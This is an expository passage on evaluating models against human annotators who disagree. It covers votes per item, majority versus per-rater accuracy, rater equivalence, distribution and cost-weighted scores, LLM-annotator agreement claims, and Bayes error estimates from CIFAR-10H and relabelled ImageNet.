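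Pandita and colleagues conclude that about 1,000 votes can be enough to account for human disagreement, usually with more than ten per item. The total is encouraging, but the ways they divide it among items are not realistic for a benchmark. At 120 votes per item, 1,000 votes cover only eight comments, and the last row of the table amounts to a single tweet. So few items can be enough in a simulation that adds the same kind of error throughout, but real models fail on particular kinds of items, and a test set of eight would probably miss them.

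Whether many votes per item help when scoring by total variation also depends on the statistic. Between 40 and 240 votes per item worked best for significance tests, but confidence intervals were narrowest with 1 to 10. In one simulation with 2,500 votes in total, the better model came out ahead on total variation 86% of the time with one vote per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. On accuracy, the corresponding figures were 86%, 65% and 23%. The last is low partly because 250 votes per item leaves only ten items, and models often tie on so few.

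The studies therefore conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores, and for that purpose new items are a better use of the annotation budget than more votes per item. In the simulations, more votes were the better choice mainly for scores that depend on each item's vote distribution. Benchmark makers who want to publish that distribution, or use it to mark ambiguous items, also need many votes per item, even if a single vote would be enough to rank models by accuracy.

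### When the same people label many items

Both sets of simulations assumed that every vote was independent of the votes on other items. Real annotators usually label many items, so one unusually strict person can affect the results on all of them. If the same $K$ people label the whole test set, the variance of a score has an additional term of the form $\sigma_{\text{annotator}}^2/K$, which adding more items does not reduce.

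*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by resampling real votes. In one part of DICES, the same 123 people had judged all 350 conversations. The researchers either drew new annotators for each conversation or drew one group and used its votes throughout. For mean absolute error, now measured between label distributions, the best number of votes per item was 40 with new annotators and 100 with a single group. Since 100 was the largest number they tested, the best number for a single group could be higher.

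In the toxicity data, the same annotators labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping these batches together raised the best number of votes per item for mean absolute error from 9 to 20, and the smallest sufficient budget from 500 votes to 1,000. For accuracy, the smallest sufficient budget rose from 500 votes to 2,500, although one vote per item was still best. On DICES, most of the smallest sufficient budgets stayed the same, but the evidence at those budgets was weaker. When the two models were closer in quality, even 50,000 votes from a fixed group did not produce a significant difference in accuracy.

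Given these results, the number of annotators matters as much as the number of votes. Ten thousand single votes from five annotators would reflect those five people's habits, while the same number from a thousand annotators would largely average out individual habits. CIFAR-10H limits this problem well because more than 2,500 workers cast equal shares of its votes.

### Asking annotators for probabilities

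A vote records only an annotator's first choice. To get more information from each person, Collins and colleagues asked the annotators of CIFAR-10S for the most probable label and its probability, a second label and probability if they wished, and any labels that were definitely wrong. The researchers divided the remaining probability among the labels that the annotator had not ruled out, then averaged the results over annotators. 248 people supplied about 6,200 answers for 1,000 images, most of which the CIFAR-10H workers had disagreed on.

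This took about six annotators per image instead of 51. The entropies of the old and new labels had a correlation of 0.60, so the two sets agreed moderately well on which images were uncertain. Networks trained on either set predicted held-out CIFAR-10H votes about equally well, with a cross-entropy of 1.37 for the new labels and 1.33 for the old ones. When each training step used one randomly chosen annotator's answer instead of the average, the cross-entropies were 1.28 and 1.29.

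Using fewer annotators did not save time. A CIFAR-10S annotator typically spent 32 seconds giving probabilities for an image, while a vote in CIFAR-10H took 1.8 seconds. Six annotators giving probabilities therefore needed about 192 seconds per image, and 51 annotators voting needed about 92. At $8 an hour, the base pay for CIFAR-10S, the probabilities would cost about 43 cents per image and the votes about 20 cents, not counting practice.

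The method could take less time if annotators gave less information. Collins and colleagues estimated that six annotators would need about 77 seconds per image if they gave only the most probable label and its probability. Training on these shorter answers gave a cross-entropy of 1.32, compared with 1.28 for the full answers, a difference within the margin of error. But they did not time the shorter task; they assumed that each of the five parts of the full task took equally long. Choosing a label may well take longer than typing a number.

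How well probabilities can replace votes depends on why people disagree. If everyone finds a blurred image 60% likely to be a cat, one careful answer can provide as much information as dozens of votes. If 60% of people are certain that a comment is offensive and 40% are certain that it is not, each answer is equivalent to a vote, and an estimate of that 60% from six answers has a standard error of 0.2. People also use probabilities differently, so one annotator's 50% may not mean the same as another's. The method is therefore most promising where experts are scarce and the uncertainty comes from the item, as with an unclear medical scan. It also needs a short list of labels, because annotators can't be expected to rule out hundreds one at a time.

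## Scoring a model against people who disagree

When a benchmark has several votes on each item, its makers can compare a model's answer with the majority label, or compare it with each vote separately and average the results. The two methods can rank the same models differently.

### Majority accuracy and per-rater accuracy

Majority accuracy is the share of items on which a model's answer equals the majority label. If $m_i$ is the majority label of item $i$ and $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, then

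$$\text{majority accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = m_i]$$

Per-rater accuracy is the model's agreement with one annotator at a time, averaged over annotators and items. If $p_i(k)$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$ for item $i$, each answer earns the vote share of the label it names:

$$\text{per-rater accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(f(x_i))$$

Suppose a test set has ten items and two possible labels. The annotators all agree on five items and split 60/40 on the other five. The table shows which items each of three models labels differently from the majority.

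| Model | Errors | Majority accuracy | Per-rater accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | two unanimous items | 80% | 60% |
| B | two split items | 80% | 76% |
| C | three split items | 70% | 74% |

A earns 3 points on the unanimous items and 5 × 0.6 = 3 on the split ones, or 6 out of 10. B earns 5 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 7.6, and C earns 5 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 7.4. A and B tie on majority accuracy, although A contradicts every annotator on two items. A also beats C on majority accuracy but scores well below it on per-rater accuracy.

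The highest per-rater accuracy a model can reach here is 80%, which is one minus the Bayes error for these votes. A model gets this score by always giving the majority label, which earns 5 + 5 × 0.6 = 8 of 10 points.

With two labels, missing the majority label lowers per-rater accuracy on an item by the item's margin. The margin is 1 on a unanimous item and 0.2 on a 60/40 item, so one error on a unanimous item lowers the total score as much as five errors on 60/40 items. The majority label still scores highest on every item, so predicting the minority label never raises the score, though the loss is smaller when the minority is large.

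With more than two labels, per-rater accuracy also distinguishes between wrong answers. One CIFAR-10H image has the published label "deer", but 33 workers chose "dog", 13 chose "deer" and 4 chose "horse". A model that answers "deer" matches the published label but not the majority label, and its per-rater accuracy is 0.26. "Dog" scores 0.66, "horse" 0.08 and "ship" 0.

### When to score against one rater at a time

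Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that per-rater scoring is usually the right choice. Their advice depends on what they call objectivity (whether each item has a correct answer regardless of what people think) and equanimity (whether an error does equal harm on obvious and borderline items).

| | Errors on clear items matter more | All errors matter equally |
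|---|---|---|
| **No objective answer** | One rater at a time | One rater at a time |
| **Objective answer** | One rater at a time | Use the true answers; without them, no panel size is safe |

When a question has no objective answer, such as whether a joke is funny, Resnick and colleagues treat the value of a model's answer as the share of people who agree with it. A randomly chosen annotator agrees with exactly that probability, so scoring against one such annotator per item gives the right result on average. Scoring against each of several annotators and averaging the scores reduces random error without adding bias.

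Scoring against majority labels does add bias. Suppose 60% of people would find each comment in a test set offensive, and a model always answers "offensive". Only 60% of people agree with each answer, but by the earlier formula for majority labels, the model scores 68% on average when each label comes from five votes and 98% when it comes from 101. Collecting more votes makes the score less accurate as a measure of how many people agree with the model.

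Resnick and colleagues prove that majority labels from panels of any size above one can also put two models in the wrong order. How large the panel must be depends on the case. In the ten-item example, suppose 60% is the share in the whole population and the makers draw a new panel for each item. C stays ahead of A, on average, with panels of up to 21 people, because small panels often choose the minority label on split items. A overtakes C only with panels of 23 or more.

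Even when an objective answer exists, errors on items that most raters get right can matter more than errors on harder items. A hospital may face greater liability for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than for missing one that only 60% would have caught. Per-rater scoring gives the first error more weight. Resnick and colleagues call it a pragmatic choice in such cases, since other ways of weighting errors could be reasonable.

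A missed tumour does the patient the same harm however hard it was to see, so the score should reflect whether the model was right. In such cases, Resnick and colleagues advise scoring the model against the truth, such as the result of a later biopsy, even if that is available for only some of the items.

When the true labels are unknown, scoring a model against human votes may be misleading. In one simulated case, a classifier is right 99% of the time, while annotators are right on 80% of the positive items and 70% of the negative ones. The classifier scores 74% against single annotators and 88% against the majority vote of five. Correcting for the annotators' error rate isn't enough, because the model may share their errors. If labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect model scores 90% against them, but so does a model that is right 80% of the time and repeats all the wrong labels.

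The ranking can be wrong too. In another of their examples, one classifier is right on 74% of items and another on 64%. The table shows each classifier's expected score.

| Scored against | Better classifier | Worse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| One annotator | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| Majority of three | 63.1% | 63.3% |

Much of the better classifier's advantage is on items where only 54% of annotators give the right answer, so votes from a few people barely reflect it. If the calculation is extended to larger panels, the worse classifier still leads with five annotators, but the better one leads with seven or more. The example therefore shows that small panels aren't guaranteed to favour the better classifier, but not that large panels are useless. As with Condorcet's theorem, large panels work if most people would give the right answer on every item, which nobody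 can check without knowing the right answers.

### How well the premises hold

Resnick and colleagues think the case with no sound method is uncommon. They argue that when the truth is unobservable, the question is usually subjective, and that obvious errors rarely do the same harm as borderline ones. They offer no data for either claim, and their radiology example shows that the same task can fall under different rules for the hospital and the patient.

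CIFAR-10 seems close to the difficult case. Each photograph shows a definite kind of animal or vehicle, and there is no obvious reason to excuse errors on blurred images if the aim is to measure recognition. But the published labels draw on the search term that found the full-size photograph, which the CIFAR-10H workers did not have. For the "deer" image above, that term is arguably better evidence of which animal was photographed than 33 votes for "dog". Corrected published labels are therefore the better standard for testing whether a model identifies the object, and per-rater accuracy is better for testing whether it classifies the small image as people do.

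The case for per-rater scoring also depends on each vote expressing the annotator's real judgement. Slips violate this assumption, but often have little effect. If annotators choosing between two labels pick the unintended one at a rate $e$, a per-rater accuracy of $a$ becomes $a(1-2e) + e$. With 2% slips, B's score in the ten-item example falls from 76% to 75%. The order of the models stays the same if slips are equally common on all items, but could change if they are more common on some kinds of item. Shared mistakes are more serious. If 70% of annotators misread an image, a model that reads it correctly scores only 0.3 on that item.

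In practice, the choice of standard may affect scores more than rankings. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents ask a person before acting when they should, scores ten models against each of three annotators and against their majority label. The models' scores varied widely between annotators, but the same three models formed the top group each time. Reversals like that of A and C require models that make errors on very different kinds of items.

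Reporting accuracy separately for clear and disputed items avoids having to choose a weight for each error. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists this among several alternatives to a single accuracy figure. In the ten-item example, A matches the majority label on 60% of the unanimous items and 100% of the split ones, B on 100% and 60%, and C on 100% and 40%.

None of these methods tests whether a model understands the minority's view. Testing that requires a system to predict how particular people would vote. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with such a task. For datasets with unordered labels, the task's error rate is the share of an item's annotators whose votes the system predicts wrongly, averaged over items. A system that predicts the same vote for everyone has an error rate of one minus its per-rater accuracy.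 A system that learns each annotator's habits can exceed the 80% ceiling in the ten-item example, because it can predict "yes" for six people and "no" for the other four. One team gave a language model ten earlier labels from each annotator to learn from.

### How many people a model is worth

A per-rater accuracy of 76% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do on the same items. Resnick and colleagues therefore propose *rater equivalence*, the smallest number of people whose pooled judgement scores as well as the model. They calculate it as follows:

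1. Set aside one vote on each item to score against.
2. Draw some of the remaining votes on the item, pool them into a prediction, and score the prediction against the vote set aside. Repeat with different draws and average the scores.
3. Do this for panels of one person, two people and so on. Larger panels usually score higher, though each extra person adds less.
4. Score the model against the same set-aside votes, and find the panel size at which people match it.

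A rater equivalence doesn't have to be a whole number. A value of 1.96 corresponds to using two people on 96% of the items and one on the rest.

How the votes are pooled greatly affects the comparison, because poor pooling understates how well people predict and so makes the model look better. After a single vote for "attack", a panel that reports vote shares would predict "attack" with 100% probability, and cross-entropy would penalize it heavily whenever the next person disagreed. Resnick and colleagues base the prediction on how people voted on other items. If 90% of the items with two votes for "attack" and one against received "attack" as their next vote, they predict 90%. In a study of whether Reddit scores predict which of two pictures people prefer, the scores did as well as 2.39 people with this method and 11.41 with vote shares.

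In one case study, Resnick and colleagues examined a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit built to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Between 10 and 20 people had labelled each comment. On a random sample of 2,000 comments, scored by cross-entropy, the classifier was equivalent to 4.24 people. After the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match the observed frequency of attack votes, it was equivalent to 7.63. The adjustment barely changed how the classifier ranked comments by likelihood of being an attack, so the difference came from how confident it was.

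Jigsaw's researchers had earlier reported that the classifier did better than groups of three people but worse than groups of five. They scored it against the majority of ten votes, used different scoring and pooling methods, and included more comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked. The figure of 7.63 is also imprecise, because panels of about that size improve very little with each added person, so a small change in the classifier's score changes the figure a lot. It is safer to conclude that the classifier performed as well as a panel of several people than that it outperformed a panel of seven.

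A high rater equivalence can also mean that the annotators were poor judges. The score measures how well the model predicts another vote from the same group. If the annotators were careless, each vote carries little information, so any competent model looks as good as a large panel of them.

### Scoring a model's probabilities

Accuracy uses only the model's top answer. If the model gives a probability for every label, researchers can instead compare those probabilities with the vote distribution. Suppose 60% of annotators say "cat" and 40% say "dog". The table gives three scores for three models, with cross-entropy in nats.

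| Model | Probability of "cat" | Answer | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60 | cat | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.90 | cat | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.45 | dog | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

Cross-entropy, the penalty that Peterson and colleagues used in training, can rank models differently depending on whether it uses votes or published labels. They found that, before any training on votes, a version of ResNet had a lower cross-entropy than VGG against the published labels (0.20 compared with 0.26) but a higher one against the votes (0.75 compared with 0.71). Cross-entropy also has no upper limit. If 49 annotators say "cat" and one says "dog", a model that gives "dog" a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty, even though the one vote may have been a mistake.

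The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. It is twice the total variation, and for two labels it can't exceed 2. Leonardelli and her co-authors used it instead of cross-entropy, citing earlier research that found cross-entropy counterintuitive. For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone rates a reply 5 out of 6 for sarcasm, a model that puts all its probability on 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and one that puts it all on 1 has a distance of 4, although the Manhattan distance is 2 for both.

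These distances can give the wrong model a better score when items have few votes, as in the earlier example with total variation. In the competition's irony data, only about five people judged each reply. Cross-entropy avoids this problem, so replacing it introduced the problem while solving another.

Overlap-based scores take the smaller of the model's probability and the vote share for each label, then add up the results. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2026), Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues propose a family of such measures, including a soft accuracy and a soft F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They found a version of the soft F1 score to be among the best measures for data on which people disagree. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) found that a soft F-score ranked systems in the same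 order as a measure closely related to cross-entropy.

When each distribution sums to one, the overlap is one minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two measures rank models identically. The overlap is easier to relate to ordinary accuracy. A model that puts all its probability on one label gets an overlap equal to that label's vote share, which is its per-rater accuracy. A model that spreads its probability as people spread their votes can get an overlap above the per-rater ceiling, up to 100%.

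Peterson and colleagues also introduced *second-best accuracy*, which compares the model's second choice with people's. Networks trained on votes did about 5% better on it than networks trained on published labels. The measure is easy to understand but poorly suited to CIFAR-10H, where images with unanimous votes have no second choice and on many others a single vote determines which label came second.

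### Weighting errors by what they cost

In the table of probabilities, F scores better than E on all three measures, although E gives the answer that most people chose and F does not. Kang and Mussmann (2026) argue in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* that comparing distributions in this way shows whether a model matches the spread of human votes, but not whether it makes good decisions. A moderation system must either remove a comment or leave it up, and its exact probabilities matter only if they change that choice.

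Their alternative for tasks with two labels is to score decisions and give each item a cost, $c_i$, for getting it wrong. The *normalised excess cost* is the cost of the model's errors as a share of the cost of getting every item wrong:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,\mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq m_i]}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad c_i = \left|\log\frac{\text{yes votes}_i + 1}{\text{no votes}_i + 1}\right|$$

With ten annotators, the cost of an error is 2.40 on a unanimous item and 0.34 on one split six to four. In the ten-item example, the excess cost is 35% for A, 5% for B and 7% for C, which ranks the models in the same order as per-rater accuracy. Kang and Mussmann also tried using the margin as the cost. With two labels, that version equals the model's shortfall from the best possible per-rater accuracy, divided by the average margin, which explains why the two measures give such similar results.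 For A, that version gives (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.60, or 33%.

They tested the measure on online comments that people had judged for toxicity and on photographs of turkeys that people had checked for injuries, among other data.

| Data | Model | Error rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Word frequencies | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Comments | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Turkeys | ResNet-50, not fine-tuned | 6.7% | 4.2% |
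| Turkeys | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 4.8% | 2.3% |

The excess cost was lower than the error rate throughout, so the models' errors were concentrated on items that also divided people. On the comments, the fine-tuned language model RoBERTa made fewer errors than the simple word-frequency model, but its excess cost was no lower. RoBERTa's gains were therefore on disputed comments, where matching the majority label means least. For most comparisons, though, the new measure would not change which model ranked higher, since its rank correlation with the error rate was about 0.95 to 0.98.

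The size of the excess cost depends on how one turns votes into costs. For the word-frequency model, it was 1.8% with the formula above, 1.6% with margins and 0.9% with entropy. The default formula also gives a unanimous item with fifty votes more than twice the cost of one with five, so margins seem safer when items have different numbers of votes.

A more basic difficulty is that agreement among annotators may not reflect how much an error matters. Kang and Mussmann warn that people could use low penalties to excuse failures on cases that affect groups few annotators belong to. If most annotators do not recognise a slur, the few who do will produce a split vote, and a model that misses the slur will receive only a small penalty. Where the real harm of an error is known, it is better to base the penalty on that harm than on votes.

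### Claims of human-level agreement

Researchers now often use language models to label text, and justify this by showing that the models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. This result depends on whether the comparison uses individual votes or majority labels.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured the difference. They took tasks from 14 political science studies, independently labelled 100 texts from each, then gave 13 language models the same instructions. A model's agreement with the majority of the three researchers was 0.08 higher on Krippendorff's alpha than its average agreement with each of them. Comparing the models' majority answer with individual people instead raised agreement by 0.07. The gain therefore seems to come from averaging out individual quirks, human or machine, and does not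 show that the models share a special insight with the majority.

A calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are two labels, and three people and a model each independently give the usual reading of a text 90% of the time. The model is then exactly as good as a person.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 82% |
| The model with one person | 82% |
| The model with the majority of the three people | 88% |
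| One of the three people with that majority | 91% |

The model's 88% looks better than human when compared with the 82% agreement between people, but worse when compared with the 91%, because each person's own vote helped decide the majority. Resnick and colleagues warn against such comparisons and advise scoring people and models against the same votes.

Researchers still compare people with each other but models with a human consensus. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), two people judged whether a language model's reasoning mentioned a particular factor, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.737. The paper then compares other models' judgments with the human consensus and describes the best model as approaching the human level. Comparing the models with each person separately would probably give somewhat lower figures.

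Nakamura and colleagues' main result avoids this problem because it compares models with individual people. Excluding the oldest model, alpha between people and models averaged 0.47 to 0.64 on the seven tasks where people agreed most, compared with 0.61 between people. On the other seven tasks, it averaged 0.29 to 0.44 between people and those models, compared with 0.28 between people. This is good evidence that recent models match these three coders, but the coders had no training or practice round, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. An alpha of 0.28 between people is also a low standard for models to match.

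Newer tests are designed to compare models and people fairly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a model with each human annotator in turn, makes an allowance for the model's lower cost, and accepts it as a replacement if it beats at least half of them. That test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by drawing a few human votes on each item, replacing one with the model's answer, and checking whether agreement among the votes gets worse. Across 18 language models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

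## The highest accuracy that disagreeing labels allow

When annotators split 60 to 40 on an image, no single answer can agree with more than 60% of them. Across a test set, such splits limit the accuracy that any classifier can reach. The gap between that limit and 100% is the *Bayes error*, the lowest possible error rate. If researchers knew the Bayes error, they could tell whether a model that scores 97% could still improve. A model that scores above the limit may have been tuned to the test set, or the limit may be wrong.

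### Estimating the Bayes error from votes

Suppose item $x$ receives label $k$ with probability $p(k \mid x)$. The best possible classifier always gives the most probable label, and it is wrong whenever the item receives a different one. Its average error is therefore

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\right]$$

With enough votes per item, vote shares can approximate the probabilities. The estimate is then one minus the top vote share, averaged over items. In the earlier ten-item example it is 20%, which is consistent with the 80% ceiling on per-rater accuracy.

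In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed this estimate for tasks with two classes. Earlier methods needed the items themselves and usually a trained model, but this one needs only the votes. The researchers could therefore apply it to accept-or-reject decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, without reading the papers. They converted reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance and estimated a Bayes error of between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023.

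Vote shares only approximate the true probabilities, and they make the estimate of the lowest possible error too low on average. Fifty votes on an evenly divided image rarely split exactly 25 to 25. Whichever label is ahead counts as the majority label, so the average minority share is about 44% instead of 50%. Ushio and colleagues proved that this bias depends on how close the votes are. With 50 votes, it is at most 2.4 percentage points on a 60/40 image and 0.2 points on a 90/10 image.

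For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, they calculate that the estimate is too low by at most 0.28 percentage points. The earlier formula of Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of up to 55.7 points, which made it useless as a guarantee. But the 0.28 figure assumes a true Bayes error of no more than 0.05%, which is a strong model's error rate on the published labels. The CIFAR-10H votes imply a higher Bayes error, so their guarantee is weaker. If it were 0.5%, for example, the new formula would allow a bias of up to 0.95 points.

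### A model below the estimated minimum

Ishida and colleagues made four two-class tasks from CIFAR-10H by dividing its ten classes into two groups. One task separated animals from artifacts, but counted birds as artifacts. Another separated land animals and vehicles from everything else. In both, the pairs that people most often confuse (cats and dogs, deer and horses, automobiles and trucks) fall in the same group, so confusing them doesn't change the two-class label. The other two tasks split the classes by their position in the official list, either odd against even or the first five against the last five.

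The researchers compared the estimated minimum for each task with the errors of four networks. The best was a Vision Transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. On all four tasks, its error on the published labels was lower than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible. Ushio and colleagues report that its error on the animal task was 0.05%, or about five images in 10,000.

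Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model was too closely fitted to the test set, which contains near-copies of some training images. When they tested it on a version with the copies replaced, its error rose slightly. The error rose much more on CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected test set, but stayed below the estimated minimum.

The better explanation is that the published labels draw on the full-size photographs, while the CIFAR-10H workers saw only the shrunken copies. Their votes were therefore less certain, which made the minimum error calculated from them too high for the published labels. That minimum is the lowest possible error for predicting another worker's vote, and a model can make fewer errors than that when predicting the published label.

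To score the model against the same kind of label, the researchers drew one worker's vote at random for each image, used it as the correct answer, and repeated this 20 times. The Vision Transformer's error rose to about the estimated minimum or slightly above it. It could hardly have been lower, because the test labels and the estimate used the same votes. But an error this close to the minimum means that the model nearly always gave the answer most workers would have given, which leaves little room to predict the votes better on these tasks.

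The same researchers also collected votes for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. The task was to separate shirts, T-shirts, pullovers, dresses and coats from the other five classes. ResNet-18, a standard network, had an error of 3.85% against sampled votes, and the estimated minimum was 3.48%. Only about a tenth of its errors were therefore avoidable, and the true share may be smaller because the estimated minimum tends to be too low.

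### Correcting distorted votes

Ushio and colleagues developed a way to use the CIFAR-10H votes to estimate the minimum for the published labels. They assume that the vote shares are distorted but still rank the images correctly, so that an image with a larger share of "animal" votes is also more likely to show an animal. Their method, *isotonic calibration*, has three steps:

1. Sort the images by their share of "animal" votes.
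2. Replace each share with a new probability. The new probabilities may never fall along the sorted list, and they must be as close as possible to the published labels, counted as 1 for an animal and 0 otherwise.
3. For each image, take the new probability of "animal" or of "not animal", whichever is smaller, and average these values.

Suppose 100 images each received 70% of their votes for "animal", and 99 of them have an animal as their published label. If neighbouring images on the list do not affect the result, step 2 changes 0.70 to 0.99, and each image contributes 0.01 to the average instead of 0.30.

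If the ranking is right, the estimate approaches the true minimum as the number of images grows, but halving the main part of the error bound takes eight times as many images. On both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the uncorrected votes gave estimates that were much too high, while isotonic calibration gave plausible ones.

Calibration alone does not make an estimate reliable. If half the images show animals, a probability of 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but it implies a minimum error of 50% even if the animals are easy to recognise. Ushio and colleagues therefore tested several calibration methods by replacing a known share of the labels, $\rho$, with random ones. This should change the Bayes error from $\beta$ to $\rho/2 + (1-\rho)\beta$, and estimates from a good method should change accordingly. Isotonic calibration was among the best on most datasets, while beta calibration,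 another common method, did much worse on both sets of images.

The assumption about ranking is least likely to hold for images that most people misread. If workers mistake a bird for an airplane, their votes place it among the airplanes. A model that recognises the bird can then do better than even the corrected minimum.

### How well people do on CIFAR-10

Ho-Phuoc (2018) tested people directly against the published labels in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. Sixty students each labelled 1,000 test images, so six people saw every image. They could study the training images first and had no time limit. On average, they gave the published label for 93.9% of the images, while the best of five networks scored 97.0%. Even the best students, one from each group of six, averaged 95.8%.

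The table compares the average student with the best network on easy and harder images. The figures for the harder images follow from Ho-Phuoc's other results.

| Images | Number | Average student | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six students correct | 7,929 | 100% | 98.6% |
| At least one student wrong | 2,071 | 70.6% | 90.5% |

The network's whole advantage came from the harder images. It made about 108 of its 304 errors on images that all six students had recognised. Ho-Phuoc suggests that networks may succeed on hard images by matching them to similar training images. With random noise added to the images, the network scored 60.9%, while one person who labelled 1,000 of the noisy images scored 90.1%. The network had not trained on noisy images, and a single person gives only a rough comparison.

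A network that outperforms the average person may still do worse than a group. In CIFAR-10H, the majority label differs from the published one on about 77 images, so the pooled workers score about 99.2%, well above the best network of 2018. A model needs fewer than about 77 errors to beat them. A model can do this because it trains on 50,000 published labels and can learn patterns that the workers had no chance to learn. It gains accuracy by disagreeing with most workers on images where they are wrong and the published label is right.

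But the published label may be wrong. For 29 images, none of the six students gave the published label, and it is impossible to tell from their scores whether the students or the labels were wrong. Finding out requires better evidence of what the images show, which several groups have tried to collect for ImageNet.

### New labels for ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. Many of these images show objects from several classes, but each has only one published label. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used image models to propose labels for each image. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each proposed label applied, and the researchers combined their answers using Dawid and Skene's method. They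 discarded 3,163 images that had no label left. On the rest, a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any accepted label.

The original labels scored 90.02% by this standard. NoisyStudent and BiT-L scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%. BiT-L might have had an advantage because it had helped to propose the new labels, but NoisyStudent had played no part in this. The researchers had also favoured the original labels by counting them as an extra vote on images of animals.

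Progress looked slower with the new labels. A gain of one point on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. NoisyStudent's lead over BiT-L shrank from 0.83 points to 0.01. The order of the models hardly changed, though, and only two pairs of adjacent entries swapped places among the 30 in the full results.

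Beyer and colleagues found one reason for the smaller gains by calculating how often a model would match the original label if it chose at random among the accepted ones. For images originally labeled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, such a model would match about 30% of the time, but NoisyStudent matched 71%. It had learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tended to use as the label. As with the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the model exceeded a supposed ceiling because the published labels did not follow the probabilities assumed in the calculation.

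### Comparisons with people on ImageNet

Early claims that networks had surpassed people on ImageNet rested on very little human data. According to Ho-Phuoc, the commonly cited human error rate of 5.1%, with five guesses allowed per image, came from one person who labelled 1,500 images. A second person labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12%.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, compared people with models more carefully. They trained five people on the 1,000 classes and counted any valid label for an image as correct. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. On the 590 classes of objects, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model. Their lead was 10% on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, because every model's accuracy fell there while the people's stayed the same.

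Two years later, the best models had moved ahead overall. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large Vision Transformer, made on 20,000 images with multiple accepted labels. They found that 298 were correct or unclear, or involved a faulty label. One was a picture of dough that the model had called a bagel. With the labels updated, the model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. The study's panel judged about 40% of the remaining mistakes obvious to anyone who understood the classes.

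The table compares ViT-3B and a stronger model, Greedy Soups, with the best person from the 2020 study on the same 1,000 images.

| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

The models' lead came from organisms, such as similar breeds of dog, and the person was slightly ahead on objects. ViT-3B's overall lead is about four images. The comparison may also favour the models a little, because the panel reviewed the models' mistakes again but reused the person's old answers without a similar review. The comparison is good evidence that Greedy Soups did better than this one person across all classes, but weak evidence about how the models compare with people who know the animals well.

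Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 validation images that have exact copies in the training set, where each copy has a different label from the validation image. On these images, ViT-3B scored 42.5% against the single published labels, but 93.4% when any accepted label counted as correct. Most of its apparent errors came from allowing only one correct label per image.

### The 2026 labels

Two recent studies from a group in Prague tested multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text and answer in words. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images of 625 ImageNet classes, leaving out most of the wild animals that are hard to tell apart. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90%. The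 gap shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

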